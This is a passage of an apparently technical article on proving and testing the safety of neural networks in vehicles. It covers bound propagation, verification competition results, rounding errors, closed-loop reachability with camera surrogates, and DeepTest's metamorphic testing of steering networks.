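Linear bound propagation then works backwards from the output. If the output is 3h₁ − 2h₂ + 1 and the tool wants an upper bound, it replaces h₁ by its upper line and h₂, which has a negative coefficient, by its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until the bound is a linear expression a·x + b in the inputs. Over all inputs within ε of x₀, the expression is at most

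a·x₀ + b + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

The tool can choose a separate α for every unstable unit and improve these values with gradient steps, much as training improves weights. Apart from rounding errors, every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser. The most successful current verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses this method on graphics processors.

The looseness comes from the gap between the two lines, and it accumulates over the layers. For z in [−1, 1] the upper line is 0.5 above the ReLU at z = 0, and for z in [−0.1, 0.1] it is only 0.05 above. Smaller input sets therefore give much tighter bounds, which is why branch and bound works:

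1. Calculate bounds for the whole set. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Search for an actual input that violates it. If there is one, stop and report it.
3. Otherwise split the set into two cases and repeat the procedure on each.

The tool can split the range of an input or the state of an unstable unit. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs, while image networks usually need splits on units. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small networks and unit states on larger ReLU networks. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, adds a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of unit states is impossible, it records the combination and avoids every later case that contains it.

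### Soundness, completeness and cost

By the usual definitions, which Luo and Liu give, a verifier is sound if it confirms a property only when the property is true, and complete if it confirms every true property. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete, as its failure to prove y ≤ 1.5 shows. Luo and Liu's own method is also sound but incomplete. It encloses the network's possible outputs in a zonotope, then uses a solver to search the zonotope for a violation. If there is none, the network is robust, but if there is one, the method returns "unknown" because the real network may never produce that output.

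Safety arguments depend on soundness. An incomplete tool wastes effort, while an unsound one can certify a dangerous network.

Sound and complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks, but no known verifier is fast on all of them. Deciding whether some input in a given range produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. This means a proposed input is quick to check by running the network once, but a fast method for finding such inputs would also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known.

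In one such problem, 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, such as "A or not B or C". A ReLU network can represent this problem. Let a, b and c be inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(b − a − c) returns 1 if the example condition fails and 0 if it holds. To rule out values in between, the network also computes ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for each input, which is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. A verifier that can determine whether all these quantities can be zero at once can therefore solve 3-SAT. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark of 100 networks built in this general way, half from solvable lists and half from unsolvable ones, so the right answer is known in advance.

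The result is about the worst case. A network with 300 unstable units has 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of unit states, but tight bounds can rule out huge numbers of them at once.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which made ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, the field's standard test. The neural version of ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five inputs that describe the two aircraft and outputs five scores, the lowest of which determines the turn advisory.

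Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear problems. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first ignores the connection between them. In the small example it might start with x = 1 and h = 0, which gives y = 2 and seems to violate the property. But the ReLU requires h = 1, which makes y = 1 and removes the violation, so the solver has to adjust the values again. If such repairs keep failing on the same unit, Reluplex splits it into its on and off cases. Here neither case allows a violation, which proves the property. Postponing the splits often makes many of them unnecessary.

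The original runs took seconds to days per property, and some never finished. The competition now uses ten properties, four tested on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for 186 cases in total. In 2025 three tools solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows users how to run such proofs in the 2026 release of its commercial engineering software.

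### The verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample scores 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. The tool with the most points on each benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others get proportionally lower scores.

A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so one wrong answer cancels 15 right ones. A tool still gains on average by answering whenever it is more than about 94 per cent likely to be right, which is far less certainty than a safety engineer would want from a proof.

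Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. The ranking depends on how many benchmarks a tool enters as well as how well it performs on them. nnenum was one of the three tools that answered every ACAS Xu question, but it came sixth after entering only 11 of the 16 main benchmarks.

Several benchmarks test regressors. Kaulen and colleagues report these results for the three leading tools:

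| What the network predicts | Weights | Inputs | Questions | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of a component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Control command for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance to a vehicle in a generated image | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantities used by databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 100% | 61.9% | 20.6% |
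| Settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 91.3% | not entered | 56.5% |

A question counts as solved if a tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample. On the Collins networks, the tools proved 39 properties and found counterexamples to 23. The power-grid benchmark was the only one of the five on which the winning tool left some questions unsolved, partly because it includes sines, cosines and products as well as ReLUs.

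### When proofs turn out to be wrong

The 2025 results also give reason for caution about the tools themselves. One benchmark had 200 questions about two image classifiers. Under the main scoring, NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, received credit for 190 proofs, and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. These add up to 219 answers, so the tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 questions. NNV still won the benchmark, which accounts for nearly all the points that α,β-CROWN missed. Under a second scoring, which accepted counterexamples that came within 0.000001 of violating the property, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong and its score for the benchmark fell from 100 to zero. The contradictions may arise because one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

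The SoundnessBench benchmark contains only false properties, with counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. Any claimed proof is therefore wrong, but the main scoring still gave NeuralSAT points for 12 and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, points for 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had proposed the benchmark. Under the more tolerant scoring, only α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no answers marked wrong. SobolBox had 437 marked wrong, and its developer calls its proofs unsound because they rest on sampling the network's outputs rather than on bounds.

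*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, presented on 24 July 2026. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck (a newcomer) and PyRAT. The organisers tightened the check on counterexamples. An input must now lie exactly within the specified set, and a counterexample that works only with a tolerance on the output earns points but cannot discredit another tool's proof.

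Vibecheck's two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Its second place is impressive, but a safety case that cites one of its proofs would depend on code that a language model mostly wrote. Any complicated verifier raises a milder form of this worry. A counterexample can be checked by running the network once, but there is no comparably easy way to check a claim that none exists. Kaulen and colleagues therefore name as a long-term goal that tools output proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. Until then, running two unrelated verifiers seems a sensible minimum.

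The 2026 competition also became more relevant to vehicles. A new format for properties can refer to several runs of the same network, which monotonicity requires. The new benchmarks include one on monotonicity in ACAS Xu and one on adaptive cruise control.

### Why weight count is a poor guide to difficulty

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved all 18 verification problems for it, but only 62.5 per cent of 200 problems for two vision transformers that their developers had deliberately kept small and shallow, with at most 76,000 weights each.

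The difficulty of a verification question depends partly on the size of the input set. Some of the VGG16 questions let only a single pixel vary, so most units stay either on or off and need no approximation. Transformers are harder partly because they multiply computed values by each other, and straight lines approximate these products badly. The transformer benchmark also excludes questions that a simple method could already settle, which makes the remaining set harder.

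A network can also have many weights without being hard to verify. One benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million weights, but many of them are zero and the networks have only two inputs. Five tools solved every question in the benchmark.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. In the small example, the first unit is always on and returns x + 1. Replacing it with ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 1 leaves the output unchanged but turns one stable unit into two unstable ones. A program called ReluSplitter automatically makes such changes to networks from ACAS Xu and other older benchmarks. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7 per cent of the resulting set, and the runner-up, PyRAT, solved 35 per cent.

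Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify. They add a term to the loss that penalises wide output bounds, so that training favours weights for which even interval arithmetic produces useful bounds. This restricts the network, so developers have to check how much accuracy it loses.

NVIDIA's 2016 steering network has 250,000 weights, no more than the largest Collins network, so its size alone would not prevent verification. But checking a property while all of its roughly 40,000 pixel values vary would be much harder than checking one over 16 sensor readings. The driving models that companies now put into cars have billions of weights, far more than any network in the competition.

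### Arithmetic on the chip

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different outputs. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. In 2026 the organisers fixed the software version and ran the check on an ordinary processor, which makes the verdict repeatable. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

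The difference can be larger in a vehicle, where developers often store numbers in 8 bits to save time and power. Suppose a chip stores the first unit of the small example in 255 equal steps from 0 to 2, and the second in 255 steps from 0 to 1. At x = 0 the first unit should return 1, but this lies halfway between two values the chip can store, and the chip rounds it up to about 1.004. The second unit returns 0, so the output is about 1.004, and the property y ≤ 1, which is true of the exact network, is false on the chip.

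The property y ≤ 1.5 still holds, because rounding can add at most about 0.006 to the exact maximum of 1. The simplest remedy for rounding is to prove a stricter property than necessary and show separately that rounding error cannot exceed the margin. In a deep network, later layers can magnify early rounding errors, so showing this requires its own calculation. A verifier can also include rounding in its bounds, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor, but these bounds cover rounding on the machine that the analysis assumes, not necessarily on the car's computer.

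Verifiers can also check the low-precision network directly. One benchmark contains traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly restricted to −1 and 1. Its properties allow every pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. In 2025, only α,β-CROWN scored on this benchmark, finding counterexamples to 43 of the 45 properties and proving none.

### Fog, glare and new objects

A more basic objection is that robustness proofs cover the wrong inputs. A proof typically covers a box around one image, which is the set of images produced by making each pixel slightly brighter or darker independently. The transformer benchmark allows each pixel to change by 1/255, or one step on the usual brightness scale. If a car travels at 30 m/s and its camera records 30 images a second, the car moves a metre between frames, so even the next frame will normally lie outside the box.

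Making the box larger doesn't help much. Suppose tarmac has a brightness of 60 and a lane marking 110, and light fog mixes 80 per cent of each with 20 per cent of a uniform 200. The tarmac rises to 88 and the marking to 128. A box that includes this foggy image must let each pixel's brightness change by up to 28. But it also includes an image in which tarmac and marking both have a brightness of 85, so the marking is invisible. No network could steer correctly from that image, so the property fails even for a perfect network.

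The best solution is to choose a set of images that matches the change in question. In a simple model of fog, every degree of fog is a mixture of the clear image and the foggiest one, so a single number between 0 and 1 describes the whole set. The verifier then has one free input instead of 40,000 free pixels. Luo and Liu build their sets this way, taking all mixtures of an original image and several altered versions. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so mixtures only approximate it, but they come much closer than a box does.

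Mixtures of images represent movement badly. If a marking is at column 10 in one image and column 14 in another, the image halfway between them shows two faint markings instead of one at column 12. A geometric set has to model the movement itself. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, uses a dense 3D map to calculate the range of brightness each pixel can take as the camera moves or turns. In 2025 the best tools answered 99 or 100 of its 100 questions. But the movements it tests are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre either way. At that size, covering half a metre of sideways drift would take 25,000 separate proofs for a single scene.

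When no formula describes a change to an image well, a learned generator can produce the altered images, and the tool verifies the generator and the network together. Kaulen and colleagues describe a test of this kind using slanted handwritten digits, in which three tools solved all 72 verification problems. The proof covers only the images the generator can produce, and these may leave out real variations.

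New objects in the image are harder still to specify. A verifier can let a patch of the image take any values and check whether the steering stays nearly the same. This requirement is reasonable for a patch of sky, where it covers every bird, balloon and lens smear that fits in the patch. It would be wrong for the road ahead, because a child who appears there should change what the car does. The engineer would need a property that distinguishes a child from a shadow, and nobody knows how to write one.

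Proofs are therefore most convincing for networks whose inputs are a few meaningful quantities, such as distances and speeds. For these networks, a box can cover the whole operating range rather than the surroundings of one recording, and an engineer can describe the situation that each point in the box represents. Even then, proving a property of single outputs may not be enough. For example, the two-unit steering network has every property checked here, but the car it steers never settles in the lane.

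## Proving safety of the network and vehicle together

Staying in the lane depends on hundreds of steering outputs in a row. To prove anything about such a sequence, an engineer has to analyze the network and a model of the vehicle together.

### The closed-loop question

A differential equation describes how the vehicle moves:

ẋ = f(x, u)

Here x is the vehicle's state, such as its position, speed and acceleration, ẋ is the state's rate of change, and u is the command. The network computes u from the state at regular intervals, and the vehicle holds each command until the next one arrives. The engineer chooses a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states and a time horizon, then checks whether any path from the starting set enters the unsafe set within that time.

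The reachable set contains every state that the system can reach from the starting set. Tools usually can't calculate it exactly, so they calculate an enclosure, which is a simpler, larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the enclosure never touches the unsafe set, the system is safe. If the two overlap, the result is "unknown", because the vehicle may never reach the states in the overlap. To prove that a system is unsafe, a tool must find an actual path that ends in an unsafe state.

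ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of such tools, includes a benchmark on adaptive cruise control. A car follows another, and a network sets its acceleration ten times a second. One cycle of the analysis goes as follows:

1. Enclose the starting states. The gap between the cars is 79 to 100 m, the following car drives at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and the lead car at 32 to 32.2 m/s.
2. Bound the network's output over all of these states, using bound propagation. Suppose the command turns out to lie between −0.5 and 0.2 m/s².
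3. Propagate the dynamics for 0.1 seconds, for every state in the enclosure and every command in that range. The lead car is 1.8 to 2.2 m/s faster, so the gap grows by about 18 to 22 cm, and the new enclosure runs from about 79.2 to 100.2 m. The tool also has to enclose the states between the two control steps, since a collision can happen there too.
4. Check whether the enclosure touches the unsafe set. If it doesn't, go back to step 2 with the new enclosure.

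A horizon of five seconds takes 50 cycles.

### How the enclosure grows

Every cycle starts from the previous enclosure, including states the vehicle can't reach, so the excess builds up. In a simple model, a car removes a tenth of its offset e from the lane centre at each step, so the correction is u = −0.1e and the next offset is e + u. A car that starts within 10 cm of the centre is within about half a millimetre after 50 steps.

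Interval arithmetic treats the offset and the correction as separate ranges, without tracking which correction belongs to which offset. If the offset lies between −10 and 10 cm and the correction between −1 and 1 cm, the computed range for their sum is −11 to 11 cm. The range grows by a tenth at each step, and after 50 steps it extends 11.7 m to either side.

Splitting the starting set reduces the error. If a tool cuts the 20 cm into 100 pieces of 2 mm and analyses each separately, the errors still grow by a factor of 117, but they start from only 1 mm either side of each piece's centre. Together, the 100 results prove that the car stays within 12 cm of the lane centre for five seconds. Proving the same limit over ten seconds would require well over 10,000 pieces.

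Keeping track of how the correction depends on the offset works much better. A tool that stores the correction as the expression −0.1e computes the next offset as 0.9e and needs no splitting. Several current tools similarly use polynomials in the starting state, plus a remainder for what the polynomial omits. Units that switch on or off and curved vehicle dynamics enlarge the remainder at each step, so the overestimate still grows, but more slowly.

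Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured how much looser enclosures become over longer horizons, using a simulated rover with an obstacle in its way. They used an older tool, NNV 2.0, to enclose the starting states from which the rover might hit the obstacle. This enclosure was 1.9 times as large as the set their own method computed for a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Their method covers the state space with a grid and calculates the worst outcome from every grid point, which avoids passing loose enclosures from step to step. However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, the rover's three variables need a million points, and the six variables of the cruise control benchmark would need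 a trillion.

### The cruise control benchmark

The cruise control network has five layers of 20 units. Its inputs are the set speed of 30 m/s, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. At the start the lead car brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s². For the next five seconds the gap must satisfy

D_rel ≥ 10 + 1.4 · v_ego

where v_ego is the following car's speed. At 30 m/s the car has to stay at least 52 m behind.

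Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results of four tools that ran on the same hardware. All four proved the cruise control property. The table also lists their times on four harder problems:

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.176 s | 2.920 s | 0.492 s | 0.120 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | not proved | no result |
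| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s | 32.6 s |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking within a speed limit | unknown | no result | unknown | no result |

immrax had the fastest time, but it analyzed a slightly different system, in which the network updates its command continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. On another benchmark, a pendulum, this difference reversed the result. The other three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement with an update every 0.05 seconds, while immrax found a violation under continuous updates.

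The starting set is narrow except for the gap between the cars, which has a generous range. Each car's speed may vary by only 0.2 m/s, both accelerations are exactly zero, and the lead car brakes in one prescribed way. Covering speeds from 20 to 40 m/s for both cars in bands of that width would take 10,000 starting sets. If each took as long as the first, JuliaReach would need about 80 minutes, so computing time is not a major obstacle with a network this small. But the safety property would be false for many of these sets, because no controller can keep a safe distance when it starts close behind a much slower car. Someone would therefore have to decide which situations the car must be able to handle.

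The property is also easy to satisfy. Even in the worst starting state, the gap exceeds the required distance by almost 27 m, and the lead car is initially the faster of the two. Five seconds later, the lead car has slowed to about 23 m/s. A following car that stayed at 30.2 m/s would still be about 67 m behind, and the required distance would be 52.3 m. It would first break the rule between six and seven seconds after the start. The four proofs are correct as far as anyone knows, but they don't show that the network brakes for the car in front, because a car that never brakes would also satisfy the property. A ten-second horizon would have made the benchmark far more informative.

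### Where the tools reach their limits

The two robot controllers in the table have the same size and do the same job, but developers trained the ordinary one on single states and the robust one on whole sets of states. CORA proved the property about 180 times faster for the robust controller. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and only 25 for the robust one. Developers who want a closed-loop proof therefore benefit from planning for it before training.

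The quadrotor has 12 state variables. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour to prove the property, and JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of the six variables that vary. On the docking problem, simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure of the reachable states grows until it is useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is a nonlinear function of the distance.

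The networks in the competition have at most about a thousand units and 12 inputs. The organisers kept the 2025 problems because several remain unsolved, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since. Sasaki and colleagues also point out that frequent control steps are themselves a problem. Most tools failed on a balancing task with 50 updates a second over ten seconds. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the starting set to 40 per cent of its width in each of four variables, which leaves under 3 per cent of its volume.

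### Replacing the camera

In all of these benchmarks, the network receives the state directly. A camera network receives pixels, so a tool needs the set of images that the camera could produce from the enclosed states before it can bound the network's output. No equation gives that set for a real road, so researchers replace the camera with a camera surrogate, a function that calculates an image from the state. The surrogate and the controller together form one function from state to command, and the cycle can run as before.

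Sydney Katz and colleagues analysed a network and vehicle together in 2022, for an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the set-up. A camera on the wing films the runway, a network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from the image, and a simple formula converts these estimates into a steering angle. The aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline. To stand in for the camera, Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which an image generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from recorded ones. The generator's inputs are the position, the heading and two random numbers that account for differences between images from the same place. The team then trained a smaller network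 to copy the generator, so that standard verifiers could handle it, and divided the starting states into 128 × 128 cells.

The images in that study are greyscale and only 8 × 16 pixels. The two random numbers also have no physical meaning, so an engineer cannot tell whether a proof that covers every value from −0.8 to 0.8 covers a wet runway.

A geometric model avoids learning the images. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides a scene into separate objects, such as a cart and the pole balanced on it. When the state changes, each object shifts or rotates in the image by a known rule. The method bounds every pixel of each object over the enclosed range of states, layers the objects on top of each other, and passes the result to the controller's verifier. Bounding a 100 × 100 pixel colour image took 4 to 26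 seconds per time step, depending on the task. The enclosures stayed useful for several steps, then loosened, apparently faster with larger images.

The enclosure is sound for the drawn scene, a guarantee that a learned surrogate can't provide. But the three test scenes are simple computer drawings from standard control exercises. The method requires a scene that splits into separate objects, and Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real-world use would need further guarantees. On a road, a lorry's shadow can fall across a lane marking and change with the sun, and a list of shifts and rotations can't describe that change.

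### Bounding the perception error

Lin and colleagues analyze the taxiing problem without images. They model the estimate given to the steering formula as the true state plus an error that can take any value within fixed limits. The analysis therefore needs only those limits, not a model of the camera or the perception network.

Lin and colleagues took the limits from a test set of runway images made in the flight simulator X-Plane. A coverage of 0.99 means the limits are wide enough to contain 99 per cent of the errors observed on those images. They proved that an aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, stays on the runway for 20 seconds at coverages up to 0.9968. At 0.997, the worst errors within the limits take it off the runway. Using the same analysis, they also found other settings of the steering formula that remain safe at 0.997, which is useful because changing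 two numbers in a formula is much easier than retraining a perception network.

A coverage of 0.9968 is the chance that a single error falls within the limits, not the chance that the aircraft stays on the runway. If the errors were independent and the aircraft used one image a second, the chance of at least one error outside the limits in a 20-second run would be about 6 per cent. At 30 images a second it would be about 85 per cent. One such error would rarely take the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer apply to that run. The proof is also cautious, because it allows the error to stay at its worst value for the full 20 seconds, while independent errors would mostly cancel out. Real errors are somewhere between these two cases, because whatever causes an error in one image, such as a patch of glare, is usually still there in the next.

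Worst-case analysis finds failures that random trials miss. For a rover navigating between obstacles, Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from every starting point on their grid. The simulations missed many of the unsafe starting states that the analysis found.

### A surrogate without random numbers

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that a GAN's random numbers are harmful in verification because the tool has to allow for every combination of them at every step. Their surrogate is a network that turns each state into exactly one image of 96 × 96 pixels. One part of its training loss is the pixel error, with more weight on the parts of the image that change the controller's command when covered. The other is the difference between the controller's commands on the generated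 and original images.

One of the four test systems is a car braking behind a stopped vehicle in the CARLA simulator. The car starts 6 to 8 m from the vehicle at 6 to 6.4 m/s, and its braking strength is also uncertain. It must not hit the vehicle, and after two seconds it must be no more than 3.5 m away. On the same ten small starting sets, the computed range for the safety margin averaged 0.48 m wide with the new surrogate and 1.83 m with a GAN.

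Geng and colleagues tried to cover the whole starting set in 800 seconds of computing, but 55.55 per cent of it remained undecided. The best competing method for choosing where to split left 60.96 per cent undecided. They traced most of the unnecessary width in their bounds to the images. In the braking system, an average of 78 per cent of that width came from bounding the surrogate and the controller, and the rest came from the car's dynamics.

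A surrogate with one image per state cannot represent a change in the light. The second part of the loss, which rewards matching the controller's commands, also ties the surrogate to the controller it was meant to test. When the team gave that part a very large weight, the commands hardly improved but the images became several times less accurate. In their words, the surrogate then "fits the given controller rather than the camera", so they kept the weight small. Matching the commands is reasonable because only the commands move the car, but a developer who changes the controller has to check the surrogate and perhaps retrain it.

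### A surrogate with a sun in it

Akinwande and colleagues keep some variation but give it a physical meaning. For colour images, their surrogate has one extra input, the height of the sun, which can range from the horizon to directly overhead. They trained it on images from CARLA alone, without reference to the controller. It has about 29,000 weights, compared with 3.86 million for the GAN that earlier researchers used for the same scene.

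The task is again to stop before a stationary obstacle, but from a much wider range of starting states, with distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s. A grid divides these states into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the procedure first simulates thousands of random runs to look for a collision. If it finds none, it calculates enclosures of the states the vehicle can reach forwards in time, splitting the cell if necessary. For cells still not proven safe, it also works backwards from a collision, enclosing all the states that could lead to it, and tries to show that the two enclosures don't overlap.

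With an existing GAN surrogate for 32 × 32 greyscale images, the procedure settled all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding a collision in each of the other 3,464. Feiyang Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 of the cells undecided in 2025. Settling all the cells took 1,043 hours on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, including about 880 hours on the last fifth. With the new surrogate for colour images, the procedure had proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498 after 550 hours. Most of the remaining 1,825 had not yet been analysed.

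A third of the cells end in a collision, but most of these collisions are unavoidable. The strongest braking in the vehicle model is 7.93 m/s², so a car at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop. Across the whole grid, roughly 3,300 cells contain a state from which even immediate full braking cannot prevent a collision. The controller can therefore be responsible for at most about 150 of the 3,464 failures with the greyscale surrogate.

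For the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original benchmark's distance estimator, an attention network of a type that verifiers handle badly, with a convolutional network. In a separate trial of ten hours per network, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. However, the convolutional network's average distance error was 38 cm, compared with 17 cm for the attention network. Choosing the network that is easier to verify may therefore result in a car that judges distances less well. Akinwande and colleagues also don't claim that their bounds account for all rounding errors.

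### The gap between surrogate and camera

All the results that use generated images are theorems about the surrogate. If the surrogate differs from the real camera in a way that affects the controller, the car can crash from a starting state that the analysis proved safe. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera, and Geng and colleagues likewise restrict their certificates to the surrogate system.

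On images that Akinwande and colleagues held back from training, the colour surrogate's typical pixel error was 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 30 of the usual 255 brightness steps. Robustness proofs for image networks often allow a change of only one step, so nobody can account for the surrogate's error by proving that the controller tolerates a change this large in every pixel. The one complete result is for greyscale images and uses a worse surrogate, a GAN whose images scored 0.449 on a measure of structural similarity where identical images score 1. Akinwande and colleagues write that such GANs reproduce the average brightness of the scene but lose its structure. The "real" images in these comparisons also came from a simulator, so the scores don't measure how much the surrogates' images differ from images of an actual road.

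Pixel errors may exaggerate the problem, because most of the image may not affect the controller's output. Geng and colleagues report that the braking command, which runs from 0 to 1, differed by only 0.025 on average over a test set. But a proof needs a limit on the difference that also holds in states near a collision, and there are few recordings of those states.

### What a statistical bound could add

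The usual reply is that engineers can measure the surrogate's error and add a margin for it. Suppose tests establish that the real car's distance to the obstacle stays within half a metre of the surrogate system's prediction in at least 99 per cent of runs, and a proof shows that the surrogate system always stops more than half a metre from the obstacle. Then the real car avoids the obstacle in at least 99 per cent of runs. Conformal calibration can give such an error bound from a sample of runs. Geng and colleagues propose a statistical bound of this kind as future work.

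The alternative is to limit the error in each image and build that limit into the analysis, as Lin and colleagues did for the aircraft. However, their coverage describes the errors in one test set, and they do not state how often errors in new images will exceed the limits. That rate would have to be very low, because a run in the braking benchmark can last 238 images. If at most one run in a thousand may contain an error outside the limits, a simple way to guarantee this is to allow no more than about four such errors in a million images. To support that rate at 95 per cent confidence, a tester would need roughly 700,000 independent images with no exceptions, and consecutive video frames are not independent. Comparing whole runs avoids the need for such a low rate per image, but it requires driving a real car towards real obstacles many times.

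The statistics apply only to runs or images drawn in the same way as the tests, including how the starting states were chosen. The proof covers every state in a cell, whereas with a 99 per cent figure the failures could all lie in one corner of the starting set. Compounding error makes this worse, because a small early difference can take the car into states that the tests rarely included.

The proof shows that the vehicle stays safe from every state in the starting set, for a stated time, if the perception error stays within a stated limit and the model of the vehicle's dynamics is right. The claim that the error stays within that limit still needs evidence. This conditional guarantee is useful because it replaces "the car must drive safely", which engineers can't test, with a requirement they can, such as "the distance estimate must be within 40 cm when the obstacle is less than 20 m away".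 When a tool finds a collision with a surrogate, it also gives engineers a specific starting state and set of conditions that they can replay in a full simulator to find out whether the car crashes there as well.

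## Searching for failures in simulation

A tester who can't prove that a network meets a requirement can still look for inputs on which it fails. Searching only requires running the network, so it works even for driving models with billions of weights. In a simulator, the tester can also try situations too rare or too dangerous to stage on a road. But the tester has to recognise a failure without knowing the right answer for every image, and check that a failure or success in the simulator would also occur in the car.

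### Tests without a correct answer

A metamorphic test runs the network on an original input and on an altered copy, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. For example, light rain should hardly change the steering, and mirroring an image should reverse it:

|f(rain(x)) − f(x)| ≤ δ

|f(mirror(x)) + f(x)| ≤ δ

The mirror test is only approximate, because a mirrored road has traffic on the wrong side. Neither test requires the correct curvature for x, so a tester can generate thousands of tests from one recording. But the tests only check consistency, so a network that always outputs zero passes both.

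Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, brought this method to steering networks. They tested three networks, called Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, that had placed second, third and sixth in a competition run by the online school Udacity. They shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated and blurred road images, changed the brightness and contrast, and added fog and rain with Photoshop effects. An altered image x′ counted as a failure if it broke the rule

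(f(x′) − t)² ≤ λ · MSE

where t is the human driver's steering for the original image and MSE is the network's own mean squared error on unaltered images. With λ = 5 the tool reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours. Tian and colleagues checked them by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms.

The total depends heavily on λ, which the tester chooses:

| λ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Combined changes |
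|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

Only the fog and combined results stay reasonably consistent across the range. Of the 6,339 failures, 4,112 came from Rambo in fog, so nearly two thirds of the total may reflect a single weakness.

The rule is also lenient. A steering value of 1 means 25 degrees, and Rambo's mean squared error was 0.05, so λ = 5 allows an error of √0.25 = 0.5, or 12.5 degrees. Epoch's mean squared error was 0.10, which allows almost 18 degrees. The least accurate of the three networks therefore had the easiest test. A fixed limit based on how far the error would move the car would avoid this.

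Some alterations change the correct answer. NVIDIA's group, for example, shifted images sideways to represent a car pointing in the wrong direction, so DeepTest could count a network as faulty for correctly steering back. To reduce such false alarms, Tian and colleagues ignored any simple alteration that changed the network's mean squared error by more than a set amount. But this filter also discards alterations that disrupt the network's steering on most images, which would be the most serious faults.

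Tian and colleagues also retrained Epoch with some of the altered images. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. But they split the altered frames at random between training and testing, so many test images probably had near-copies in the training set. The result shows that the network can learn to handle this artificial fog, but real fog may look different.

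### Comparing networks with each other

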